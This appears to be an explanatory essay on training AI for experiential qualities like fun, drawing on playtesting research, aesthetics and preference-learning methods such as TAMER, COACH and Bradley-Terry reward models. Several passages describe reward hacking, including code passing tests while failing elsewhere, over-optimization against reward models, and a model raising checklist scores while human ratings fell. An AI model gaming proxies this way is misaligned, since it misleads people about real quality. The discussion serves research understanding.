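# Training AI for fun, delight and other qualities that only users can judge

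## What makes a quality one that only users can judge

An experiential quality is a property that exists only in a person's experience of using a thing. A game has rules, pictures and code even if nobody plays it, but the fun exists only when somebody does. The delight of a good story and the felt clarity of a good explanation are also experiential qualities. AI systems now write games, stories and explanations, and their developers want to train them to do it well. But much of the recent progress in AI came from training on tasks where a program can score the result, and nobody has a program that scores how fun a game is.

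### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it tries. The score is a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a request, and training shifts probability toward answers with higher rewards.

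A reward is verifiable when a program can compute and confirm it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as examples a proof checker for logic, test runs for code, a database lookup for facts, and the win or loss of a game. Training then maximizes E[verify(y, y\*)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where y is the model's answer, y\* is the known correct answer, and E is the average over many requests and answers. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the policy π for drifting too far from the reference model π_ref. The formula needs a y\*, or at least a test that can take its place. The fun of a game provides neither, even though a program can check who won.

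Programs can check whether a small browser game runs and can be won, but a tedious game passes these checks as easily as a gripping one. *CreativeGame* (2026) describes a program that runs nine checks on a game's code in under ten milliseconds, including whether the brackets balance and whether the loop that redraws the screen ever starts, and subtracts 0.20 from the score for each error. A second stage can load the game in a browser, send some basic inputs, and mark the game as playable if the picture appears and there are no errors. Another program could search for a winning sequence of moves.

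Whether a program runs is therefore a proxy for whether it is good, a measurable target that training optimizes in place of the quality people want. Even verifiable rewards can be proxies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that code can pass the available tests and fail on inputs those tests omit. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a failed test is strong evidence that an answer is wrong, while a passed test is much weaker evidence that it is right.

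*AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared automated checks with human ratings of games. AI models built 3D browser games modeled on commercial titles, and 63 screened annotators played 979 of them and rated each against the quality of its original. Separately, an AI agent tested every game with six pass-or-fail gates and a 41-item checklist of functions. The gates caught broken games. But among the games that people rated, the rank correlation between checklist score and human rating was only 0.174, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the 715 games that scored 80 or more on the checklist, it was 0.025.

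The gap widened when a model revised its games to meet the checklist. Over three rounds of revision on 15 games, a model that received checklist reports raised its checklist score by about 4 points on average, but its human ratings fell by about 3.4. When the model received players' scores and comments instead, the ratings rose by about 5. Some of the players who commented also rated the revised games, which inflates that gain. When Zhou and colleagues excluded those players, player-guided games still led checklist-guided games, but the lead shrank from 8.9 points to 3.7 in one software set-up and from 7.9 to 5.0 in the other. The ratings measured how close a game came to commercial quality, which is similar to fun but not the same.

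Some developers have a model test for bugs and a person judge whether the result is good. For *AI GameStore* (2026), a collection of 100 AI-written games, a language model wrote test scripts and fixed bugs until each game passed. A person then played it and asked for changes until it was good.

When no program can score an output, people usually do. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. Annotators, who are paid to rate outputs, compare them in pairs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives every output a score r such that the probability of a person preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. The score r then serves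 as the reward. It is also a proxy, and training hard enough against it can raise the score while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

### Why the check is missing

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a question can be hard to answer. It may be hard to compute, because it takes a lot of calculation, or hard to quantify, because it is unclear what numbers should go into the calculation. Whether a game is cooperative or competitive is neither hard to compute nor hard to quantify. The expected payoff of an unfamiliar board game is mainly hard to compute, since a machine can calculate it given an agreed idea of how the players play. Weighing human lives against irreplaceable works of art is hard to quantify, but the calculation is trivial once somebody has assigned the values. Fun is hard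 in both ways, and faster computers don't help with it fully because nobody can write the formula for fun.

Collins and colleagues also note that a question ψ about a game could break into sub-questions, one for each factor that matters, such as whether the game is fair, whether it calls for strategy and how long it lasts. To make a formula from these, somebody must still choose the factors and decide how to add them up. Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek (2004), in *MDA*, a much-taught account of game design, concede that no formula gives the mix of elements that will result in fun. *RLVE* (2025) similarly puts creative writing among tasks whose rewards "cannot be algorithmically defined".

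A formula for one person's fun would not cover everyone else, because tastes differ. Two people who disagree about a painting may both be reporting accurately, unlike two people who disagree about a sum. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces, then separated the taste the women shared from the private taste peculiar to each. Private taste made up 75 percent of the total for the artworks and 40 percent for the faces. Collins and colleagues collected about 20 opinions on the fun of each of 121 board games, letting people define fun as they wished. For some games the answers formed two clusters, in which case the average may describe no one. Reward models have the same problem because they usually learn from pooled judgments. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that treats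 such disagreement as information about people rather than as measurement error.

These qualities also depend on use. Hunicke and colleagues divide a game into mechanics, dynamics and aesthetics. Mechanics are the rules, down to the data and algorithms. Dynamics are how the rules play out once players act on them. Aesthetics are the emotional responses that the designer hopes to evoke. The designer can change only the mechanics directly and has to evoke emotions through them, whereas the player feels the emotions first and works back to the rules.

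Their example is Monopoly. The rule that a player pays rent doesn't look dull on paper, but in play the rich grow richer and the poor poorer, until only one or two players still care how the game ends. Some of this can be calculated. The odds of two dice give the average time for a lap of the board, and a simulation could trace how quickly the money piles up, but it wouldn't show that players get bored. Even the obvious fix, a tax on the leaders, needs a playtest, in which people try the unfinished game, because fiddly tax arithmetic may bore players in a new way.

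Hunicke and colleagues regard this unpredictability as special to games, since the events of play are unknown when the product is finished. A poem is the same on every reading, but someone still has to read it to judge how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that, for David Hume, knowing that a sonnet has the same form as a beautiful one is no reason to think it equally beautiful.

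These obstacles call for different remedies. When there is no formula for a quality, a reward model can learn it from examples, but more examples do not settle whose taste the model should learn. A rating given before use is also only a prediction. Participants in the study by Collins and colleagues judged the games from descriptions, without playing them, so they rated how much fun they expected the games to be.

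### Fun, delight and the feeling of having understood

Consumer researchers Oh and Pham (2022) define fun as pleasurable engagement combined with a sense of liberation, a temporary release from psychological restriction. Novelty, the company of others, spontaneity, and boundaries in time or space that set the activity apart make fun more likely. Several of these lie partly outside the product, so the same game can be fun among friends on a free evening and a chore for someone who has to finish it by Monday.

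Delight is briefer than fun and is a response to something particular, such as a turn of phrase or a joke. One sentence can delight a reader in the middle of a dull story, while fun has to last through an activity. Delight may also fade on a second look. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), describes a "florid and superficial" beauty that pleases at first and soon palls, so a rating may depend on when the user gives it.

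Felt understandability, a reader's sense of having followed an explanation, differs from the other two qualities because it can be partly checked by something outside the feeling. Hume describes an old view that a sentiment "has a reference to nothing beyond itself", whereas a judgment of the understanding refers to some matter of fact and can be wrong. The feeling of having understood has features of both, because it includes a belief about what the reader can now do, and a comprehension test can show that belief to be false. Fun includes no such belief, so although a player may misreport it out of politeness or forget it afterward, no test could show that the enjoyment was mistaken.

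### Whose judgment counts

The experience belongs to the end user, the person the thing was made for, and that alone is a strong reason to ask them. Hunicke and colleagues show how a game of tag would change for three audiences. For children aged three to seven, it should offer discovery and a baby who shows surprise. For girls aged seven to twelve, it should have more challenge and perhaps a story, and for men aged 14 to 35 it becomes a military stealth game. A sincere verdict from the wrong audience would still be useless. Hume, usually cited on the side of critics, partly agrees. He says that an orator speaks to a particular audience, and that a critic from another age or nation must take up that audience's situation before judging the speech.

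Training needs many judgments, and end users are hard to gather before a product is finished. Annotators can supply judgments from the start, under common guidelines. They don't need to be skilled writers, because, as Lambert notes, people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. But Lambert leaves open whether labels given at work transfer to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

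In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and question whether annotators' answers are preferences at all. They argue that annotation works reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. "Fun" seems at least as open to different interpretations. In their data, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. That figure may not hold for games, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Rating conditions also matter. The median session in the study by Zhou and colleagues lasted 73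 seconds, which is enough time to notice bad steering but hardly enough to find out whether a game is still fun on the third evening.

Experts are the remaining candidates, and Hume made the classic case for them. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. For Hume, taste is a feeling, but some people detect causes of the feeling that others miss. His true judge has good sense and delicate perception, has practiced for a long time and compared many works, and is free from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) similarly argues that, in training AI to write, preferences from non-expert annotators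 cannot certify expert quality.

Hume thought critics' authority was limited because some differences of taste come from age or temperament and are blameless. A reader's favorite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no critic can correct that. Experts and players also disagree about games in practice. Steve Bromley, a games user researcher, writes in Games User Research's *Find the fun* that in his experience players' fun scores have never predicted critics' reviews.

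Zhou and colleagues offer a rare direct comparison of feedback from experienced developers and from players. Developers' notes raised players' ratings of the revised games by 3.2 points, while players' feedback raised them by 5.1. The developers' notes improved the weakest part of each game slightly more. The comparison was not quite even, because players judged the outcome and their feedback included scores as well as comments, while the developers wrote only short critiques. Still, it suggests that it is sensible to have experts find the faults and the intended users decide whether the repairs worked.

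### The case for checkable parts

Many researchers would object that a quality no one can check as a whole may still be checkable in pieces. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) turns a hard-to-verify request into a set of small criteria and has a language model judge each one, so that an answer which meets some of them earns partial credit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such rubrics, maintains that splitting quality into criteria makes it possible to verify when no verifiable reward exists. In *Why "Fun" Is a Terrible Design Goal*, Hoffstein (2026) argues that "make it more fun" is too broad to guide a design decision and should give way to distinct experiences such as mastery or surprise. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (2024) reports that symmetry and curved contours please people fairly reliably, even though individual differences explain at least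 half the variance in aesthetic judgments. Hume compared general rules of art to the key on a leather strap found in a wine barrel, which vindicated the tasters who had noticed leather and iron, because such rules help to convince someone who cannot perceive a quality directly.

Many faults that spoil an experience, such as a crash or a missing restart button, are facts about the product that can be checked without asking players. Dividing fun into criteria such as mastery and surprise makes feedback more precise, but only players can report whether those criteria are met, because mastery and surprise are experiences too.

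Zhou and colleagues had annotators rate games overall and grade them on stability, playability, visual quality and interactive feedback. Among games built for the same task, these four grades accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in overall ratings, but the same people gave both sets of scores. When half of the raters graded the parts and the other half graded the whole, the correlation was only about 0.43, partly because smaller groups give noisier averages. The four grades do help predict the overall rating, but in this case people had to play the games to give them.

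## How playtests measure an experience

Only players can report whether a game is fun, so studios have spent decades working out how to collect those reports. Pagulayan, Steury and colleagues (2018), in *Designing for fun*, recall that "playtesting" once meant inviting your best friends to play an unfinished game in return for pizza. But friends are kind, and they tend to resemble the people who made the game. Researchers now recruit strangers from the intended audience and record each session in several ways. They watch and listen to players, give them questionnaires, log their moves and sometimes attach sensors to their skin. Games User Research describes combining methods like this as very common. Valve (2007), the studio behind *Half-Life 2*, advised developers to treat their designs as ideas and their playtests as experiments that test them.

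### Watching and listening

In a usability session, a researcher watches one person play and may ask them to think aloud, saying what they are trying to do and what puzzles them. This is the best way to find out why a player is stuck. It can also show that players are succeeding in the wrong way.

*A survey method for assessing perceptions of a game* (Davis, Steury and Pagulayan) describes a mission in *Halo: Combat Evolved*, a Microsoft shooting game, that the designers had built to be most fun at close range. Novices instead shot enemies from far away with assault rifles. The tactic worked, so a count of completed missions would not have revealed a problem. The designers changed the aiming mark so that it turned red only when the player was fairly near an enemy, and they made enemies run for cover when someone fired from a distance. In follow-up sessions, players moved closer, liked their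 weapons better and seemed to enjoy the game more.

Davis and colleagues call the reports of greater satisfaction anecdotal. Observation showed where players stood when they fired. The designers believed that close combat was more fun, but a few cheerful remarks gave this only modest support. A session of this kind typically involves about eight people, and if one or two of them struggle with a mission, nobody can tell whether it is too hard for players in general. Repeated cursing is a good sign of frustration, but a silent player may be bored or absorbed. Asking players to think aloud helps tell these apart, but it makes them narrate a game they would normally just play.

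### Repairing a game between one player and the next

Watching players is most useful when developers act on what they see. In *Using the RITE method to improve products*, Medlock, Wixon and colleagues (2002) described a fast way to do this, which they named Rapid Iterative Testing and Evaluation. In an ordinary usability study, researchers test a fixed version and then write a report. Under RITE, the team meets after each participant and sorts problems by how clear their causes and fixes are. If both are obvious and the fix is quick, the team makes it before the next participant arrives. If the fix will take longer, they start on it and switch to the new version when it is ready. If the cause is unclear, or the test itself may be to blame, they watch more people first.

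The case study tested the tutorial of *Age of Empires II*, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The 16 participants had never played a game of this type but wanted to try one. Before testing, the team listed what everyone should be able to do after the tutorial, such as moving units and scrolling the map. The first participant was confused for a long time by an instruction to chop wood, because there were no trees on the screen. The team put trees in view and taught players how to look for more, and none of the other 15 participants had the problem.

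Another repair failed. Participants told to "train" swordsmen sent their villagers to the barracks, expecting to convert them, but the game makes swordsmen from food and gold. Six of eight participants got stuck. The team noticed that the game used "train" in some places and "create" in others, and settled on "train" throughout. The next participant made the same mistake. The team changed the word to "create", and the next seven participants had no trouble. Altogether the team found 31 problems and repaired 30, and six of its 36 repairs were second attempts.

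After the last change, six more participants encountered none of the repaired problems. If a problem would affect a share p of players, the chance that n players all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that six players all avoid a problem is therefore about 12 percent (0.7⁶) if it affects 30 percent of players, and 53 percent if it affects 10 percent. From this, Medlock and colleagues put the likelihood that their repairs had worked at 88 percent for the more common problems and 47 percent for the rarer ones. Those percentages are actually the chances that at least one of the six would have encountered a problem if its repair had failed. Small groups catch common problems but miss many rare ones.

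The team counted failures and errors but did not measure enjoyment. *Rapid Iterative Testing and Evaluation (RITE)*, a page in the software company GitLab's handbook, likewise states that the method gives confidence only about usability. Usability and enjoyment rarely conflict in office software, but a game has to be challenging. If a team removed every obstacle from a puzzle, players would make no errors because they would have nothing left to solve.

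### Asking a larger group

Davis and colleagues designed their survey method to measure enjoyment directly. They recruit people who match a profile of the intended buyers. For a basketball game, this means people who have played other basketball games but not the one under test. Participants sit at identical stations with headphones on and can't see one another's screens. They play as they would at home, usually for the first hour of the game. They then rate how much fun they had, along with the pace, graphics, controls and other elements, and write down what they liked and disliked.

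A typical test has 25 to 35 participants and takes a few hours, because they all play at once. Thirty separate two-hour usability sessions would take 60 hours. But in the group test, nobody sits beside the players to ask why they gave their ratings.

A rating on its own means little. Davis and colleagues point out that if 70 percent of players liked the animations in a basketball game, that might be poor or excellent for a game of its type. They ask the same questions in every test so they can compare a game with its rivals or its own earlier versions. When they tested *Brute Force*, a squad combat game, players found the second mission too long and too restricting. The designers shortened it and brought forward later missions, which they expected to be more fun. A second playtest confirmed that players had more fun with the new arrangement. Because the designers made both changes at once,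 the ratings could not show how much each had contributed. Medlock and colleagues also mention this danger.

The first hour of a game matters because people who dislike it often quit. But an hour of testing cannot show whether the game stays fun, so Davis and colleagues were experimenting with play diaries, kept outside the laboratory, to study later play.

The developers of *Halo 3* also tested it on both people who knew the game very well and people who were new to it. Matthew Burns describes a conference room at Bungie, the studio that made the game, where staff could play an unfinished version every afternoon on about 20 consoles. Employees are always available and notice small changes, but they can't experience the game as newcomers. The public then played a test version. *Beta convinces Microsoft that Halo 3 will light a fire* (Fortt, 2007) reported that 820,000 people played it for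 more than 12 million hours in four weeks.

### Play logs and bodily signals

Those hours average more than 14 per player, which is good evidence that many people wanted to keep playing. It is weaker evidence about the wider public. Davis and colleagues caution that volunteers for early versions are usually keen and expert, and that they play at home in uncontrolled conditions.

Software can log every death, pause, retry and departure without interrupting anyone, but the logs don't show what those events meant to the player. A spot where players die 20 times may be badly lit, or it may be a fight they enjoy enough to tell their friends about. A player who quits may be bored or may have to cook dinner. Coming back the next day is a better sign of enjoyment because it takes time, but people also return out of habit, to keep up with friends or to collect a daily bonus. Companies log the same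 signals in live products on a far larger scale and can train AI systems on them.

*Tracking real-time user experience (TRUE)* (2008) describes a system that researchers at Microsoft built to combine logs with other evidence, including what players thought of the game, because logs alone could show what happened but not why. Asking players a brief question right after a mission can reveal whether a defeat was thrilling or infuriating, although it also interrupts the game.

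Sensors on the body can record signs of players' feelings without interrupting play. They usually measure heart rate, the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweat), and activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning. Conductance follows arousal closely enough to show when something exciting happened, but arousal accompanies triumph, terror and rage alike. Facial muscle activity helps distinguish pleasure from displeasure, though people also smile when embarrassed.

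In *That's Entertainment*, an article about the research on *Halo 3*, Wixon and Pagulayan recall an approach to design based on the James-Lange theory that bodily activity causes emotion, rather than the reverse. In their account, people infer their emotions from that activity and its context. A sensor records only some of the activity and none of the context. Researchers must at some point ask people whether they were having fun to learn which pattern of signals goes with it, so errors in the answers also affect a model built on bodily signals.

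### What questionnaires measure

A single question about fun produces a score but doesn't show why players gave it. Longer questionnaires divide the experience into scales, each made up of several questions about one thing, such as challenge or immersion. To check the division, researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. Answers should do so more within a scale than between scales. If answers about flow and immersion always rise and fall together, the questionnaire has not separated the two, even if it labels them as different scales.

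The Game Experience Questionnaire, one of the most widely used, has seven scales: competence, immersion, flow, tension, challenge, positive feeling and negative feeling. Law, Brühlmann and Mekler (2018), in *Systematic review and validation of the Game Experience Questionnaire (GEQ)*, collected answers from 633 people and found no evidence for this structure. They also found that researchers often cited misleading sources for the questionnaire, partly because its official source was for years a "manuscript in preparation". If a study using this questionnaire reports a gain in flow but not in immersion, the two scales may not be measuring separate qualities. The answers could still show that people liked one game better than another, but a much shorter questionnaire could show that too.

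The Player Experience Inventory has fared better. Its ten scales cover practical matters, such as ease of control and clear goals, and more personal ones, such as mastery, curiosity and meaning. In *Independent validation of the Player Experience Inventory*, Perrig, Scharowski and colleagues (2024) found that it generally held up, though the immersion scale had problems. Ten factors fitted their data best, or eleven when they also measured enjoyment. Since enjoyment was a separate factor, a researcher who wants to measure it should ask about it directly and use the other ten scales to look for reasons why players did or didn't enjoy the game.

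Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski based *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006) on self-determination theory, which holds that people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. To measure how well a game met each need, they asked players whether they felt free to make interesting choices, capable, and connected to others. In their experiments, players who reported more autonomy and competence also enjoyed the games more. In a survey of online multiplayer gamers, how well a game met each of the three needs independently predicted enjoyment and the intention to keep playing.

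These measures are most useful for diagnosis. If players report that they don't feel competent, a designer knows to look at the difficulty or the instructions. But the measures cover conditions that tend to produce enjoyment, and a game can meet those conditions without being much fun. A developer who trained a system on competence scores alone might get games that make players feel more skilled than they are.

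A low score may also reflect the player more than the game. *User Research in the Games Industry* (Nichols, 2007) describes a player who rates a shooting game as "not fun" because she has played few of them, misunderstands how the aiming works and does badly as a result. Her rating is useful if the game is aimed at newcomers, but not if it is aimed at veterans.

### Why comparisons often beat ratings

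Most questionnaires use ratings, such as a score from one to five. In *Ratings are overrated!*, Yannakakis and Martínez (2015) argue that researchers should ask people to compare things instead. One player's "very" may be another's "extremely", even if both had the same experience. When one person chooses between two games, this difference doesn't affect the result, because that person judges both games on the same personal scale.

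Yannakakis and Martínez also object to averaging ratings. Suppose two players give game A a 3 and a 5, and game B two 4s. The averages are equal, but the experiences are equal only if the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Many people avoid the ends of a scale, so the step from 4 to 5 may be much larger. The ratings show only an order, and Yannakakis and Martínez hold that treating them as quantities adds information the players never supplied. They cite earlier work in which the same participants gave both ratings and comparisons. The ratings were less consistent than the comparisons and more affected by the order in which people had tried things.

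*When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) shows mathematically that asking people only which of two options is better can recover the true ranking more accurately than asking for a graded answer (much better, slightly better, slightly worse or much worse), even though graded answers seem to give more information. The result is about ranking in general, not fun in particular, but it offers some reassurance to researchers who collect only plain choices.

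There is also a serious case for ratings. *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* presents a proof that methods using ratings can outperform every method that uses only the ranking, even when the raters' scales are badly miscalibrated. A score can carry some information about how good a thing is, and all of it is lost when only the order is kept. Yannakakis and Martínez themselves mention a study in which a standard statistic that treats ratings as quantities gave much the same results as one that uses only their order.

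When people have already given ratings, one compromise is to keep only their order. O'Neill, Delany and Mac Namee propose treating ratings as an ordered set of preferences to reduce the effect of raters' biases. Yannakakis and Martínez recommend ordering each person's ratings separately and never comparing one person's numbers with another's. A player who gave one level a 4 and another a 2 would count as preferring the first. This method doesn't work if each player has rated only one game. Davis and colleagues often work with data of that kind, and they rely on groups large enough for differences in how people use the scale to average out.

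Researchers who playtest two versions of a game have good reason to use a separate group for each, because a player who tries a second version already knows the controls and the story. Novelty can make the first version seem fresher, or practice can make the second seem easier, so the player's choice can depend on the order of play as well as the versions themselves. A comparison also doesn't measure how enjoyable either game is on its own, so one of two tedious games will always win. The scores that a reward model learns from comparisons are also only relative.

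Researchers can cancel out some effects of order by having half the players start with each version. Suppose 55 percent of players would choose version A over version B if order made no difference, but the version played last gains 10 percentage points. If everyone plays A first, only 45 percent will choose it, and B will wrongly appear more popular. If half play A first and half play it last, 45 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second will choose it, which averages to the correct 55 percent.

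Memory is harder to deal with. Davis and colleagues distrust surveys about games people played long ago, because one respondent may have finished the game while another quit after ten minutes, and both are reconstructing the experience from memory. Yannakakis and Martínez suggest discarding comparisons between things a person rated many hours apart. Their advice suits short sessions, but it rules out most comparisons between a game's first evening and its tenth.

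### How many players it takes

Even when players remember both versions perfectly and the order of play is balanced, detecting a small difference in enjoyment takes many players. Suppose again that 55 percent of players prefer version A and 45 percent prefer B. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, while accepting a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

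If players had no preference, A's share of n comparisons would vary around one half with a standard error of 0.5/√n. The researcher reports a difference only if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. A true share of 55 percent will exceed that threshold four times in five if it is another 0.84 standard errors above it, or about 2.8 standard errors from one half in total. The gap of 0.05 must therefore equal 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = (2.8 × 0.5/0.05)² = 784. The researcher needs about 780 comparisons, preferably each from a different person, because ten answers from one player mostly repeat that player's taste.

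With 30 players, at least 21 would have to choose A before the researcher could conclude that A was better, and there is only about a 7 percent chance of that. Detecting a 70 to 30 preference takes fewer than 50 comparisons, but halving the original gap, from 55 against 45 to 52.5 against 47.5, raises the number needed to more than 3,000. Ratings have the same problem. Two groups of 30 players, about the size that Davis and colleagues use, give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. That is enough to identify a mission that drags, but not to choose between two good versions of a jump. A larger sample also won't correct a bias. If everyone plays A first and this skews their choices, testing 780 players will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

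A game can rank higher for polish than for fun, as a recent contest for games made with AI shows. In *AI Browser Game Jam 4* (2026), held in August, people gave 1,034 ratings to 126 games, scoring each one overall and for fun, graphics, audio, theme and use of AI. *Plug & Prosper* came first overall and in every category except fun, where it came eleventh. *Technical Debt* came third overall, tenth for graphics and 52nd for fun. *Sketching Fish* came seventh overall, fourth for graphics and 54th for fun. However, the median game received only seven ratings, so these rankings can't prove much.

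People evidently took "overall" to mean something other than "fun". A developer who trained a system on the overall scores would reward good pictures and sound as well as enjoyment, perhaps at the expense of enjoyment. The gap between a game's scores is more trustworthy than its exact rank, because the same people gave both scores. The ten people who rated *Plug & Prosper* gave it an average of 4.5 for graphics and 3.6 for fun. It placed eleventh, but if one of them had given it one more point for fun, its average would have risen to 3.7, ahead of the game that placed eighth with 3.667.

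## Training with a person in the loop

Designers decide what to change after a playtest, but in training an algorithm makes the changes, so it needs people's reactions in a form it can compute with. Some researchers have a person watch the system act and press a button to approve or disapprove. Others show the person two examples of the system's behavior, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the answers. Both approaches have to use the person's time sparingly, because a computer can produce behavior far faster than anyone can judge it.

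### Approval and disapproval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which lets a person train a system with two keys, one for good and one for bad. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of many earlier actions earned a reward that arrives late, such as a win at the end of a game. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences when judging it, so TAMER treats each key press as a judgment of what the system has just done.

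The system learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. When the trainer gives a signal h, the system computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and moves its prediction part of the way toward h. If it predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8 and the prediction rises. If the trainer gives no signal, the prediction stays the same, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

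Human reactions are slow. In one task, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer pressed a key to judge one action, the car had already taken another. TAMER therefore divided the credit or blame among the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each one.

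Knox and Stone had nine people train systems to play Tetris, with about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real experiment. By the third game, the systems were averaging about 66 cleared lines per game. Three rival methods that learned without a trainer made no progress in their first 100 games, although two of them eventually cleared more than 300,000 lines per game. Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for cleared lines, which a program can count, so the experiment showed how quickly people can teach a known goal but didn't test whether they can teach a system their own tastes.

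TAMER works best if the trainer's opinion of an action stays the same throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the system improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, but the dog's moves were fixed in advance. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog behave badly gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8. People who had seen it behave well gave the same step −10.8, and those who had already seen the detour twice gave it −18.3.

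MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison with the system's current behavior. They model feedback with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the total future reward expected if the system takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual, and V is the total expected if it carries on as usual from the start. If its usual behavior is worth 2 and a new action is worth 5, the action has an advantage of 3 and deserves praise. Once the system always takes that action, V is also 5, the advantage is zero, and the trainer can stop praising it. If the system later adopts a better action worth 8, going back to the old one has an advantage of −3. COACH uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly, so that praised actions become more likely and scolded actions less likely.

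The difference mattered in training a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, a trainer taught it five behaviors in under two minutes each, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler behaviors and tended to lose what it had learned. In one test with TAMER, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, and later gave it a single reward for the same thing. The robot then drove off, because the single reward was smaller than the approval TAMER had predicted and so TAMER lowered its prediction, whereas under COACH any praise strengthens the behavior.

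The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to time feedback for COACH, so these results may overstate how well the method works. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including the kind it was designed for, and proved that a modified version converges for all three. The finding about the dog doesn't depend on the algorithm, though, and it probably applies to fun as well, since a player may praise a mediocre level after playing a dreadful one.

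### From comparisons to a reward

Having a person judge the system as it acts is practical when learning takes minutes, but a neural network may need thousands of hours of practice to learn a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge less than 1 percent of the behavior and trained a reward model to score the rest. In interactive evolution, by contrast, people themselves pick the outputs used to produce the next ones.

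The policy acts in a simulated world, and the software cuts its behavior into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the answers so far. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn higher scores, and the person compares clips of its new behavior. These steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while the person answers.

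To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and these scores add up to a total, R. As with other reward models, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(R₁ − R₂). Written out in full, that is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

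If clip 1 scores one point more than clip 2, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the person will prefer clip 1, whether the totals are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, where the gap between two players' ratings corresponds to a chance of winning.

The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the person's answer, and training makes it as small as possible:

loss = −[μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1)].

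If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they called the clips equal, both are one half. Suppose the model scores clip 1 higher by 1, which gives it a 73 percent chance of being chosen. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chose clip 1, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if they chose clip 2. The loss from a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence. With a difference of 3, the model gives clip 1 a 95 percent chance, and the loss is about 0.05 if the person agrees and 3.05 if not. Each choice also pushes the two scores apart or together in proportion to the probability the model gave the other clip. In the first example, that is 0.27 if the person chose clip 1 and 0.73 if they chose clip 2.

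People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. When two clips' scores differ by 10, the plain formula assigns almost no probability to such a slip, so one careless answer could distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which limits the model's confidence in any choice to 95 percent. They also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

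In their best-known result, the researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to flip backward, land upright and do it again. They themselves made the 900 comparisons used to train it, which took less than an hour, or an average of less than four seconds each.

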